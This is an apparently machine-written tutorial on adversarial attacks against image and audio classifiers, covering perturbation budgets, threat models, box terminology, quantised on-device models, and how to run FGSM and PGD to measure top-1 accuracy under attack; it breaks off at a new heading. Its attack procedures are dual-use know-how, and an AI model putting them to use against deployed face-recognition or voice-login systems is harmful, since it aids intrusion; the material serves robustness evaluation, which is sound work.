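# Black-box and white-box attacks on image and audio classifiers: how to run them and how to report top-1 accuracy under attack

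## Adversarial examples, top-1 accuracy and quantised classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An audio classifier does the same for a short recording. Nearly all are now neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed that a slight, well-chosen change to an image can make these networks return a different label, although the picture looks the same to a person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such an input.

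Classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples after more than a decade of work on the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% once an attack may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range. The 0% is the network's top-1 accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy or adversarial accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs that it still labels correctly after the attack. This figure is easy to get wrong, and the errors usually make it too high.

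### From pixels and sound samples to a label

A classifier receives a list of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a 32 × 32 image has 3,072 numbers and a 224 × 224 image has 150,528. One second of audio at 16,000 samples a second has 16,000 numbers. Many audio classifiers first turn these samples into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency band has at each moment, and then treat it as an image. For example, the classifier in *Speech Recognition* (2018) uses spectrograms of only 28 × 28 grey pixels.

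The numbers then pass through layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by learned weights, adds learned offsets (biases) and applies a simple non-linear function. The values that come out of the layers along the way are the activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and these scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. A function named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

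$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The top-1 label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

The loss measures how wrong the network is during training. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In the example it is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each *input* number. The result is the input gradient, which has one value per pixel channel or sound sample. The sign of each value shows whether to raise or lower that input number to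 increase the loss. Not every attacker can obtain this gradient, which is why what the attacker knows matters so much.

### Norms and the budget ε

In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for the input $x$, and every input number lies between 0 and 1. For an input with true label $y$, a change $\delta$ makes an adversarial example within the budget ε if

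$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The first condition requires a wrong label, and the second requires the change to the input to be small. The third rules out impossible images, such as one with a pixel brighter than white.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ is a norm, a way to measure the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the ones in common use:

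- $L_0$ counts how many inputs changed, however much each one moved. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a change to ten pixels may alter thirty numbers. Other papers count the numbers.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It can stay small when many inputs each move a little.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input. It sets no limit on how many inputs move.

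Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that found that such norms reasonably approximate how different two images look to a person, but they add that no norm measures this perfectly.

The most common budget for small colour images is an $L_\infty$ change of 8/255, which allows each red, green and blue value to go up or down by at most eight levels. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, so eight levels become 8/255, or about 0.031.

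Readers can't interpret a perturbation budget, ε, without knowing the pixel scale. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) writes a limit of eight levels as ε = 8 because it keeps pixel levels from 0 to 255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives ε = 0.007 for a change of a single level because the network it attacks converts pixels to a different range. Using one paper's ε in another paper's code can easily double or halve the intended strength of an attack.

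### A linear classifier, attacked by hand

Take a classifier with two classes and three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It computes a margin, the first class's logit minus the second's:

$$m = 2a - b + 0.5c$$

The classifier chooses the first class when the margin $2a - b + 0.5c$ is positive. At the input (0.4, 0.7, 0.2), the margin is 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose that the first class is correct and that the attacker may move each input by 0.06. The weights on $a$ and $c$ are positive and the weight on $b$ is negative, so the attacker lowers $a$ and $c$ and raises $b$. The new input is (0.34, 0.76, 0.14), and its margin is 0.68 − 0.76 + 0.07 = −0.01, so the classifier no longer chooses the first class.

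No other change within that limit lowers the margin further. Each input can lower the margin by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the smallest possible margin is the original margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 − 0.06 × 3.5 = −0.01. The attack changes the label only if ε is above 0.2/3.5 ≈ 0.057. If this attack fails on a linear model, no other attack within the same limit can succeed.

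This classifier is "robust up to 0.057" only in the $L_\infty$ norm. In $L_2$, the smallest change that brings the margin to zero has length 0.2/√5.25 ≈ 0.087, while the change above has length 0.104. In $L_0$, changing one input is enough, since lowering $a$ from 0.4 to 0.29 takes the margin to −0.02.

With three inputs, the attacker needs a change of 15 brightness levels, which a person might well see. Real images are far easier to attack because they have many more inputs. As Goodfellow and colleagues explain, the $L_\infty$ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the margin grows with their number. If 3,072 inputs had weights of average size 0.1, a budget of 8/255 could move the margin by 9.6. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects on the margin mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the signed step on a linear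 model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a large budget that suits these images because almost all their pixels are black or white.

In the hand-worked case, the gradient of the margin is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5), at every input. In a deep network the gradient changes with the input, so a single step along its signs is only a guess at the worst change. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

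### Accuracy in the worst case

Let $\Delta_i$ stand for all the changes that the budget allows on test input $x_i$, those with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ that leave a valid input. Top-1 accuracy under attack on $N$ test inputs is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta_i}\ \mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right].$$

The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, one harmful change among all the permitted ones is enough to reduce the input's score to 0. An input that the classifier gets wrong from the start also scores 0, because "no change" is among the permitted changes. So $A(0)$ is the clean accuracy, and $A$ can only fall or stay level as ε grows. Scionis and colleagues calculate the same quantity by finding the smallest change that fools the classifier on each input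 and counting the share of inputs for which that change is larger than ε.

Attacks rarely optimise this formula directly, because a score that is either 0 or 1 provides no useful gradient. They increase the loss instead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined the corresponding quantity for the loss as the average, over the data, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, and then trained networks to reduce it.

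Nobody can compute the minimum for a large network by trying every change. Even if the attacker keeps to whole brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 leaves 17 choices for most of the 3,072 numbers in a small image, so the number of possible images has nearly 3,800 digits. An attack examines a tiny fraction of them. If it finds an adversarial example, the input is not robust. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack missed it, and the input counts as correct in both cases. An attack can therefore overestimate the true accuracy but never underestimate it, which makes the measured accuracy an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 400 of 1,000 inputs wrong after an attack. Its true accuracy under attack is at most 60%. If a second attack finds adversarial examples for 150 of the remaining inputs, the bound drops to 45%, and later attacks that fail cannot raise it again.

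PixelDefend, a defence, had scored 75% accuracy on small colour images at a budget of eight levels. Uesato and colleagues tested the same classifier at the same budget, but replaced the original attack with a search that does not use the network's gradients. Accuracy fell below 10%.

A lower bound on accuracy under attack requires a proof that no permitted change can alter the label. Carlini and Wagner note that such proofs are much harder to carry out in practice. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound only if the attack stays within the permitted changes. Code that exceeds ε or produces pixel values outside the valid range may report an accuracy below the true one, in which case the figure is not a valid upper bound.

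### Quantised classifiers

Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. A quantised classifier stores its weights, activations or both in fewer bits, most often as 8-bit integers and at the extreme as −1 and 1. The 32-bit version of the same network is its full-precision twin.

Classifiers on small devices usually have to be quantised to fit in memory. According to Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, machine-learning systems on microcontrollers commonly fit in under 1 MB of memory, and often in 64 to 256 kB. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, lists a very small image network with 0.47 million parameters, which take up about 1.9 MB at 32 bits each and about 0.47 MB at 8 bits. Abushahla and colleagues also report that an 8-bit multiply-and-add uses roughly a twentieth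 of the energy of a 32-bit one.

The standard mapping comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. A stored integer $q$ represents the real number

$$r = S(q - Z),$$

where the scale $S$ is the distance between neighbouring values and the zero point $Z$ is the integer that represents exactly 0. To go from $r$ to $q$, the software divides by $S$, rounds to the nearest integer, adds $Z$ and cuts off whatever falls outside the available range, which is 0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit numbers. With $S$ = 0.01 and $Z$ = 100, the value 0.637 becomes 164, which stands for 0.64. The value 2.0 would become 300, so it ends up at 255, which stands for 1.55. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, call the first kind of damage rounding error and the second clipping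 error, and they point out that the two pull against each other. A larger scale clips less and rounds more coarsely. Zero needs an exact integer because networks pad the edges of images with zeros, and an error there would recur in every layer that pads. Some papers flip the sign of $Z$, among them Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, so parameters do not always carry over from one codebase to another.

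Weight-only quantisation shrinks the stored file and needs no sample data, because the weights can be inspected directly, but the device still calculates in floating point. If the activations are quantised too, the device can calculate in integers. The range of the activations depends on the input, so someone has to run sample inputs through the network first and record the ranges, which is called calibration. Google's *Post-training quantization* guide suggests around 100 to 500 samples. In a fully integer model, the input is also rounded.

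Post-training quantisation applies all this to a trained network. It takes little compute and often works well, but it can fail badly. Krishnamoorthi tested 8-bit weights and activations on a 1,000-class task, with a single scale for each layer's weights. ResNet-50 kept 75.0% top-1 accuracy, against 75.2% at full precision, but MobileNet-v1, a smaller network for phones, fell from 70.9% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Using a separate scale for each filter within a layer brought it back to 70.3%. Jacob and colleagues had earlier described the likely cause. Weights in different parts of one layer can differ in range by more than a factor of 100, and a scale that suits the largest is too coarse for the smallest. "8-bit" alone is therefore not a sufficient description of a classifier under test, and its clean accuracy needs checking before anyone attacks it.

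Quantisation-aware training computes the network's outputs with rounded weights and activations, but keeps a full-precision copy of the weights and applies the updates to that copy. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training uses the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if rounding changed nothing. Attackers who need gradients through the rounding face the same problem. Krishnamoorthi found that quantisation-aware training brings 8-bit networks to within about 1% of floating-point accuracy. With 4-bit weights, the accuracy loss was 2% to 10% and was largest for small networks.

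The linear classifier from before shows how quantisation can affect an attack. Rounding its weights to multiples of 0.3 gives 2.1, −0.9 and 0.6. The margin at (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the attack that fooled the original now fails, leaving a margin of 0.114. However, the input (0.3, 0.8, 0.2), which the original puts in the second class with a margin of −0.1, now has a margin of +0.03 and changes class without any attack. Rounding has moved the boundary, so the failed attack alone doesn't show that the classifier is more robust overall. Whether quantisation makes real networks more robust overall has to be tested, and *David and Goliath* (2024), which evaluates ten attacks and six defences on three quantised networks for microcontrollers, describes it as an open question.

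### The datasets

Published tests of these classifiers draw mostly on a few public datasets:

- CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks.
- ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. Xiao and colleagues give its size as 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and attacks usually run on the validation images.
- Visual Wake Words has photographs in two classes, with a person and without, and is a common test for vision on microcontrollers.
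- Speech Commands has one-second recordings of single English words. The full set holds 105,829 clips of 35 words, with 11,005 of them for testing in *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022). Some papers use an earlier release, or keep ten words and sort everything else into "unknown" and "silence", and their accuracies are not comparable with 35-word ones.
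- ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second recordings of everyday sounds, such as rain and barking dogs, in 50 classes.

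## Stating what the attacker knows, may change and may ask

The same classifier may score 0% against an attacker who has its weights and 80% against one who gets a single attempt and no feedback. An accuracy under attack therefore needs a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses similar headings in its taxonomy of attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend a threat model even for researchers with no interest in security, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or can be refuted trivially, for example by replacing the whole image.

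Threat models also limit comparison. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against directly comparing attack success rates across threat models or goals. (The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal.)

### The goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the wrong label the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these conditions as $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$ and $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $C(x^{adv})$ is the label the classifier gives the adversarial input, $y$ is the true class and $y^*$ is the chosen one.

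Top-1 accuracy under attack measures how well an attack meets the untargeted goal, because every wrong label lowers it. If the attacker wants a cat to be labelled a truck and the classifier labels it a dog, the targeted attack has failed but the accuracy has still dropped. A targeted success rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that accuracy is 70%. The two goals are the same only when there are two classes, as in Visual Wake Words.

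Sometimes only one kind of error matters to the attacker. A burglar wants a camera to miss a person and gains nothing if it detects a person in an empty room, so the relevant figure would be accuracy on pictures with people in them. In voice login, a targeted attack means getting into one particular person's account. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, explain that this is harder than causing any error at all, because the sound has to be close to that person's stored voiceprint.

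The threat model also has to define what counts as a wrong output. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change from the classifier's original label as wrong. Under that definition, an attack succeeds even if it changes an incorrect label to the correct one.

### The permitted change

The norm, ε and the input scale limit the size of the change, but the threat model must also state where the attacker makes it. Most research assumes that the attacker edits the pixels or sound samples directly. Kamel and colleagues call this digital delivery "over-the-line" and distinguish it from "over-the-air" attacks, in which a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone records it along with echo and background noise. For audio, the threat model must also state whether the attacker edits the waveform or the spectrogram. An attacker who edits the spectrogram skips the conversion from waveform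 to spectrogram that a real recording has to go through.

Attacks on a defence should respect its stated limit. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5. An adversarial example with an $L_\infty$ change below 0.1 may be a useful finding, but it doesn't disprove that claim. They also concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but justify using them because a classifier that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

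### Queries and data

A query is one input sent to the target model to observe its output. The threat model should state the maximum number of queries per attacked input. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see, lists rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as practical restrictions on that number. Unlimited queries can also be realistic, for example when the attacker owns the hardware but the model runs in an encrypted part of the chip.

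An attacker with suitable data can train a surrogate model, a classifier that stands in for the target. Suya and colleagues ask how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data and whether there is enough of it to train a decent model. They found no attacks designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier could easily download ImageNet but not the hospital's scans. In published tests, the attacker usually has better data. Costa and Pinto, in *David and Goliath*, give their attacker the complete test set.

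### From full access to none

An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's architecture and weights, and so can run it on their own computer and calculate its input gradient. Attackers have this access to every published model and to many models inside phone apps. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones and small devices. The format doesn't support gradients, and existing tools could convert only 16 of the 244 models to one that does, often failing on 8-bit data types and on operations specific to TensorFlow Lite. Their own tool converted 92.6% of the models. Attacks then succeeded 89.03% of the time, against 10.23% for earlier methods that relied on surrogates, and changed the input by a hundredth as much. *ModelObfuscator* (2023)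 describes a countermeasure that disguises the model so that existing conversion and attack tools fail on it, though an attacker who can write new tools may still succeed.

An attacker who knows only the architecture cannot calculate the target's gradient but can still run a transfer attack. This means training a surrogate with the same architecture, attacking the surrogate, and trying the resulting inputs on the target. An attacker is in this position when a company advertises that its product uses MobileNet but keeps the weights on a server.

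An attacker who can't calculate the gradient can estimate it from class scores. They raise one input number slightly and see how the score changes, which gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient. Doing this for every number in a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image, and a one-second recording takes 16,001. Practical score-based attacks need far fewer. Many commercial services return scores only for the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for that situation, so they built another. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, an existing attack that uses only the label mostly beat the new attack. More access never weakens the best possible attack, because an attacker can ignore extra information, but published attacks that use the extra information can still be weaker than those that don't.

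If the target returns only a label, small changes to the input usually leave the output unchanged. Decision-based attacks therefore often start from an input that the target already mislabels and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong. A face-recognition lock that reports only "match" or "no match" is a typical target. Kamel and colleagues consider accept-or-reject answers the closest to those of voice-login systems in production.

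The last attacker can't query the classifier at all before sending the final input. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to get past a victim's classifier that its writer can't test beforehand. Attackers in this position usually use a transfer attack. Some systems accept inputs from outsiders but never show them the result, which leaves the attacker in much the same position.

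### Why "grey-box" and "black-box" need a definition

Researchers name these levels differently. Costa and Pinto, like Kamel and colleagues, call access to class scores grey-box and access to the label alone black-box. Two papers on quantised classifiers with the same first author also differ in their terms. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (Song, Fallon and Li, 2020) has no grey-box category and uses "black-box" for any attacker who sees only inputs and outputs. *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021) adds "grey-box" for an attacker who knows only the architecture.

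| Source | Knows only the architecture | Sees class scores | Sees only the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *David and Goliath* | no name | grey-box | black-box |
| Kamel and colleagues | no name | grey-box | black-box |
| Song and colleagues (2020) | no name | black-box | black-box |
| Song and colleagues (2021) | grey-box | black-box | black-box |
| Carlini and colleagues | no name | black-box | black-box |

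A "grey-box accuracy" from *David and Goliath* and one from the 2021 paper by Song and colleagues thus involve attackers with almost nothing in common. The term "white-box" is also ambiguous. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from security conferences and found that one calls an attacker who knows everything except the training data "white-box", while another calls the same attacker "grey-box". Even a "no-box" attacker knows nothing in one paper, while in another they have a surrogate and part of the training data but can't query the target.

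Apruzzese and colleagues advise researchers to drop the box terms and specify exactly which output the attacker sees: the label only, the label with its score, the top few scores, all scores, or the logits. A report should therefore state what the attacker can read, what each query returns, and how many queries they get, as in "reads the architecture, sees all ten scores, 5,000 queries per image". The terms "score-based", "decision-based" and "transfer" already supply part of this, because each names what the attack relies on. Anyone who keeps "white-box" should list what it includes. Readers of older papers should rely on each paper's definition rather than the box term.

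### What a quantised target adds

For a quantised classifier, the threat model should also state whether the attacker knows the bit-width, scales and zero points, and whether they have the full-precision version. Costa and Pinto's attacker always knows that the network is quantised, but gets the scales and zero points only in the white-box setting. This division is sensible because the device needs these numbers to run the model, so someone who extracts the complete model will normally find them with the weights, while someone limited to queries will not.

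The input's scale determines which changes remain after rounding. Suppose a classifier rounds its inputs to multiples of 0.04. If the attacker raises an input from 0.48 to 0.495, the classifier rounds it back to 0.48. If they raise it to 0.501, the classifier rounds it to 0.52, nearly doubling the intended change. The threat model should therefore specify whether ε applies before or after rounding.

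Access to the full-precision original of a quantised classifier can matter as well. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Tale of Two Models* that the quantised copy sits in phones and cameras, while the original may be on a better-protected server. They designed an attack that fools the quantised copy but not the original, so a company checking the input against the original would notice nothing. On quantised ImageNet classifiers, the attack succeeded 92.3% to 97% of the time when the attacker had both models. An attacker with only the quantised copy had to train a full-precision imitation of it first, and succeeded 71.1% to 96.2% of the time. With neither model, the success rate was 30.3% to 77.2%. Hao and colleagues call the second case "semi-blackbox", but Costa and Pinto would count it as white-box because the attacker has all the weights of the deployed classifier.

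Researchers disagree about what to call an attack that converts an integer network back to floating point and takes the gradients from that copy. Costa and Pinto consider it a transfer attack, because the gradients don't come from the integer network. Zhou and colleagues call it white-box, and report that the outputs of most converted models barely differ from those of the originals. Writing "gradients from a floating-point copy of the extracted model" avoids the disagreement.

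### Whether white-box tests are realistic

The case for testing with full access starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that one should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender some secrets, if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker can't extract them through queries. This allows random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a classifier on a phone are also a poor secret, because replacing them means retraining the network, and Zhou and colleagues extracted such weights by unpacking apps.

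A classifier that withstands every possible white-box attack will also withstand attackers who know less, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says white-box evaluation became the most common kind because these attacks are strong. However, a single gradient attack can be much weaker than the best possible attack, as it was on PixelDefend. An attacker with the weights can also search without gradients, so a white-box evaluation should include such searches.

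The opposing case is based on what attackers do in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues report finding no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. They also looked at some 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that had left a company's phishing detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the few they examined more closely used decades-old tricks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders have neither gradients nor a way to send queries.

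For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders have what they need for a white-box attack, while 34.6% reported that outsiders have what they need for an attack without access to the model. Among respondents, 36.5% allow outsiders no queries, about 16% allow fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allow between 100 and 1,000 queries, but 8 of the 11 published query attacks they compared need a number in that range.

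Query counts can also be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries, but its entry took two people 42 days. The third-place team used 608 queries, and its entry took one person 12 days. An attacker who pays for working time would probably choose the second method.

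For classifiers on devices, the case for white-box testing is stronger. The lack of known incidents is weak evidence against it, since a successful adversarial example can look like an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The survey by Grosse and colleagues counts the access that companies grant, across all kinds of AI systems, but Zhou and colleagues took models that the app makers had released without gradient access. Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which 41% of apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all. If a classifier runs on a server with well-guarded weights, the operator learns more about likely attacks from a test with realistic query limits. That test still can't support a claim that the classifier itself is robust, because such a claim has to hold even if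 the weights leak.

### A threat model for an 8-bit keyword spotter

A keyword spotter detects a few spoken commands. Costa and Pinto list word spotting among the widespread uses of machine learning on very low-power devices. The threat model below is for a hypothetical spotter trained on Speech Commands audio sampled 16,000 times a second.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Ten words plus "unknown" and "silence"; 8-bit weights, activations and input; quantised after training |
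| Goal | Untargeted: any label except the true one |
| What the attacker can read | Architecture, integer weights, biases, all scales and zero points, and the code that computes the spectrogram, all from the device's firmware; not the full-precision twin |
| Data | The public training recordings and all test recordings with their labels; no power to alter the training data |
| Permitted change | $L_\infty$ with ε = 64/32,768 (about 0.002) on samples scaled from −1 to 1, applied to the waveform before the spectrogram and before the classifier rounds its input; the result must be a valid 16-bit recording |
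| Delivery | Digital, with no loudspeaker or microphone |
| Queries | Up to 10,000 per recording on the attacker's own copy, which returns all 12 scores; each gradient calculation counts as one query |

The ε of 64/32,768 lets the attacker change each sample by up to 64 steps of a 16-bit recording, and a listener may still hear the change. The query limit reflects the tester's computing time, since nobody can restrict how often an attacker queries their own copy of the model.

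Someone who has only the sealed device faces a much harder task. They can't read the weights, they learn only which word the device reacts to, and they have to play each sound aloud. At one second per query, 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 recordings would take more than 11 days of continuous playing. An accuracy measured this way would differ from the first both because the weights are hidden and because the sound travels through the air. To measure how much protection hiding the weights gives, the tester should still deliver the sounds digitally and withhold only the weights and the scores.

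## Running white-box attacks

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find a harmful change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) sorts gradient attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack searches within a given budget ε for the change that raises the loss most. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, with no preset limit on its size.

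A tester can measure top-1 accuracy with either a fixed-budget or a minimum-norm attack. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester counts the inputs that keep their correct label at the chosen ε. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input, from which the tester can calculate accuracy at every ε. If the distances for five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness levels, accuracy is 60% at an ε of four levels and 40% at eight. A fixed-budget attack can also estimate these distances if the tester repeats it at different budgets. Cinà and colleagues double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have a range that contains the smallest successful budget, then narrow that range.

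### The fast gradient sign method

Close to an input $x$, the loss changes roughly in proportion to each input number, so $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the input gradient. If every $\delta_i$ must lie between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when each one equals ε with the sign of $g_i$. Goodfellow and colleagues named the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

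$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The same signed step fooled the three-input linear classifier earlier. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead subtracts the signed gradient of the loss for the chosen class $t$, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. The attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values.

FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a network mislabel 89.4% of altered handwritten digits at ε = 0.25. After they trained the same kind of network on FGSM examples, the error rate fell to 17.9%, but this measures resistance to FGSM only. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), later researchers found that networks trained this way resist white-box FGSM better than black-box attacks, because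 their gradients had become misleading. Taking a small random step before the gradient step partly overcame this problem. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. It is useful for checking that the gradient code runs, but accuracy under FGSM shouldn't be the main result reported.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test in 2017, repeats the signed step at a smaller size, each time with a fresh gradient:

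$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each input number, and clip to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every number by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
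3. Cut each number back to within ε of its original value, then to between 0 and 1.
4. Check the label, and save the input if the label is wrong.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random point. The input counts as broken if any run breaks it.

If a pixel's original value is 0.010 and the budget is 8/255 (0.031), the pixel may end up anywhere from 0 to 0.041. If it is at 0.038 and the gradient pushes it up, a step of 2/255 (0.008) takes it to 0.046, and the projection returns it to 0.041.

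In the $L_2$ norm, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. If the total change $\delta$ becomes longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards cannot lengthen the change, because the original pixel values are valid.

Saving the input at step 4 matters because the last input an attack reaches is not always the best one. According to Cinà and colleagues, many attack programs return only the last input.

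### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A small example shows how these three settings interact. Suppose that the attacker can change a single input by $d$, with ε = 0.1, and that the classifier's margin is

$$m(d) = 0.078 - 4d + 50d^2 .$$

The label flips when the margin is negative, which happens only for $d$ between about 0.034 and 0.046. At $d = 0$ the slope is negative, so FGSM jumps to $d = 0.1$, where the margin is 0.178, more than twice its starting value. PGD with a step of ε/4 moves to 0.025 and then alternates between 0.05 and 0.025. The margin is 0.009 at 0.025 and 0.003 at 0.05, so the label doesn't flip in 20 steps, and more steps wouldn't help. With the step halved to 0.0125, PGD reaches 0.0375, where the margin is −0.002 and the label flips. Random starts also help. With the larger step, about half of them lead to a point inside the interval where the label flips, so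 all five of five starts miss it about 3% of the time.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found similar behaviour in real networks. They ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. Except at very small step sizes, the loss plateaued after a few steps, below the level that a better step-size rule reached. The best fixed step size also varied between classifiers. PGD with 1,000 steps therefore isn't necessarily stronger than PGD with 100 steps.

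Before attacking the full test set, a tester can check for convergence on a fixed sample of, say, 1,000 inputs:

1. Run PGD with one start and 20 steps, then with 40, 80 and 160, until doubling the steps changes the accuracy by less than half a percentage point.
2. Repeat with a much larger and a much smaller step size, such as 2ε and ε/10.
3. Add restarts one at a time and count how many further inputs each one breaks.
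4. Change the loss function or the attack, and see whether inputs that had survived now fail.

Suppose that the first start breaks 480 of the 1,000 inputs (including those the classifier got wrong before the attack) and the next four break a further 21, 9, 4 and 1. The accuracy is 48.5%, and more restarts of the same kind will barely change it. A flat curve shows only that this attack will break no more inputs. The PGD run that alternated between 0.025 and 0.05 also had a flat curve, so steps 2 and 4 are as necessary as the others.

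Repetition alone can require a great deal of computation. In Croce and Hein's comparison, their attack lowered every published accuracy except one, which came from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 gradient computations per image. That PGD attack left accuracy at 52.81%, while their test gave 52.84% with much less computation.

### What the path of an attack reveals

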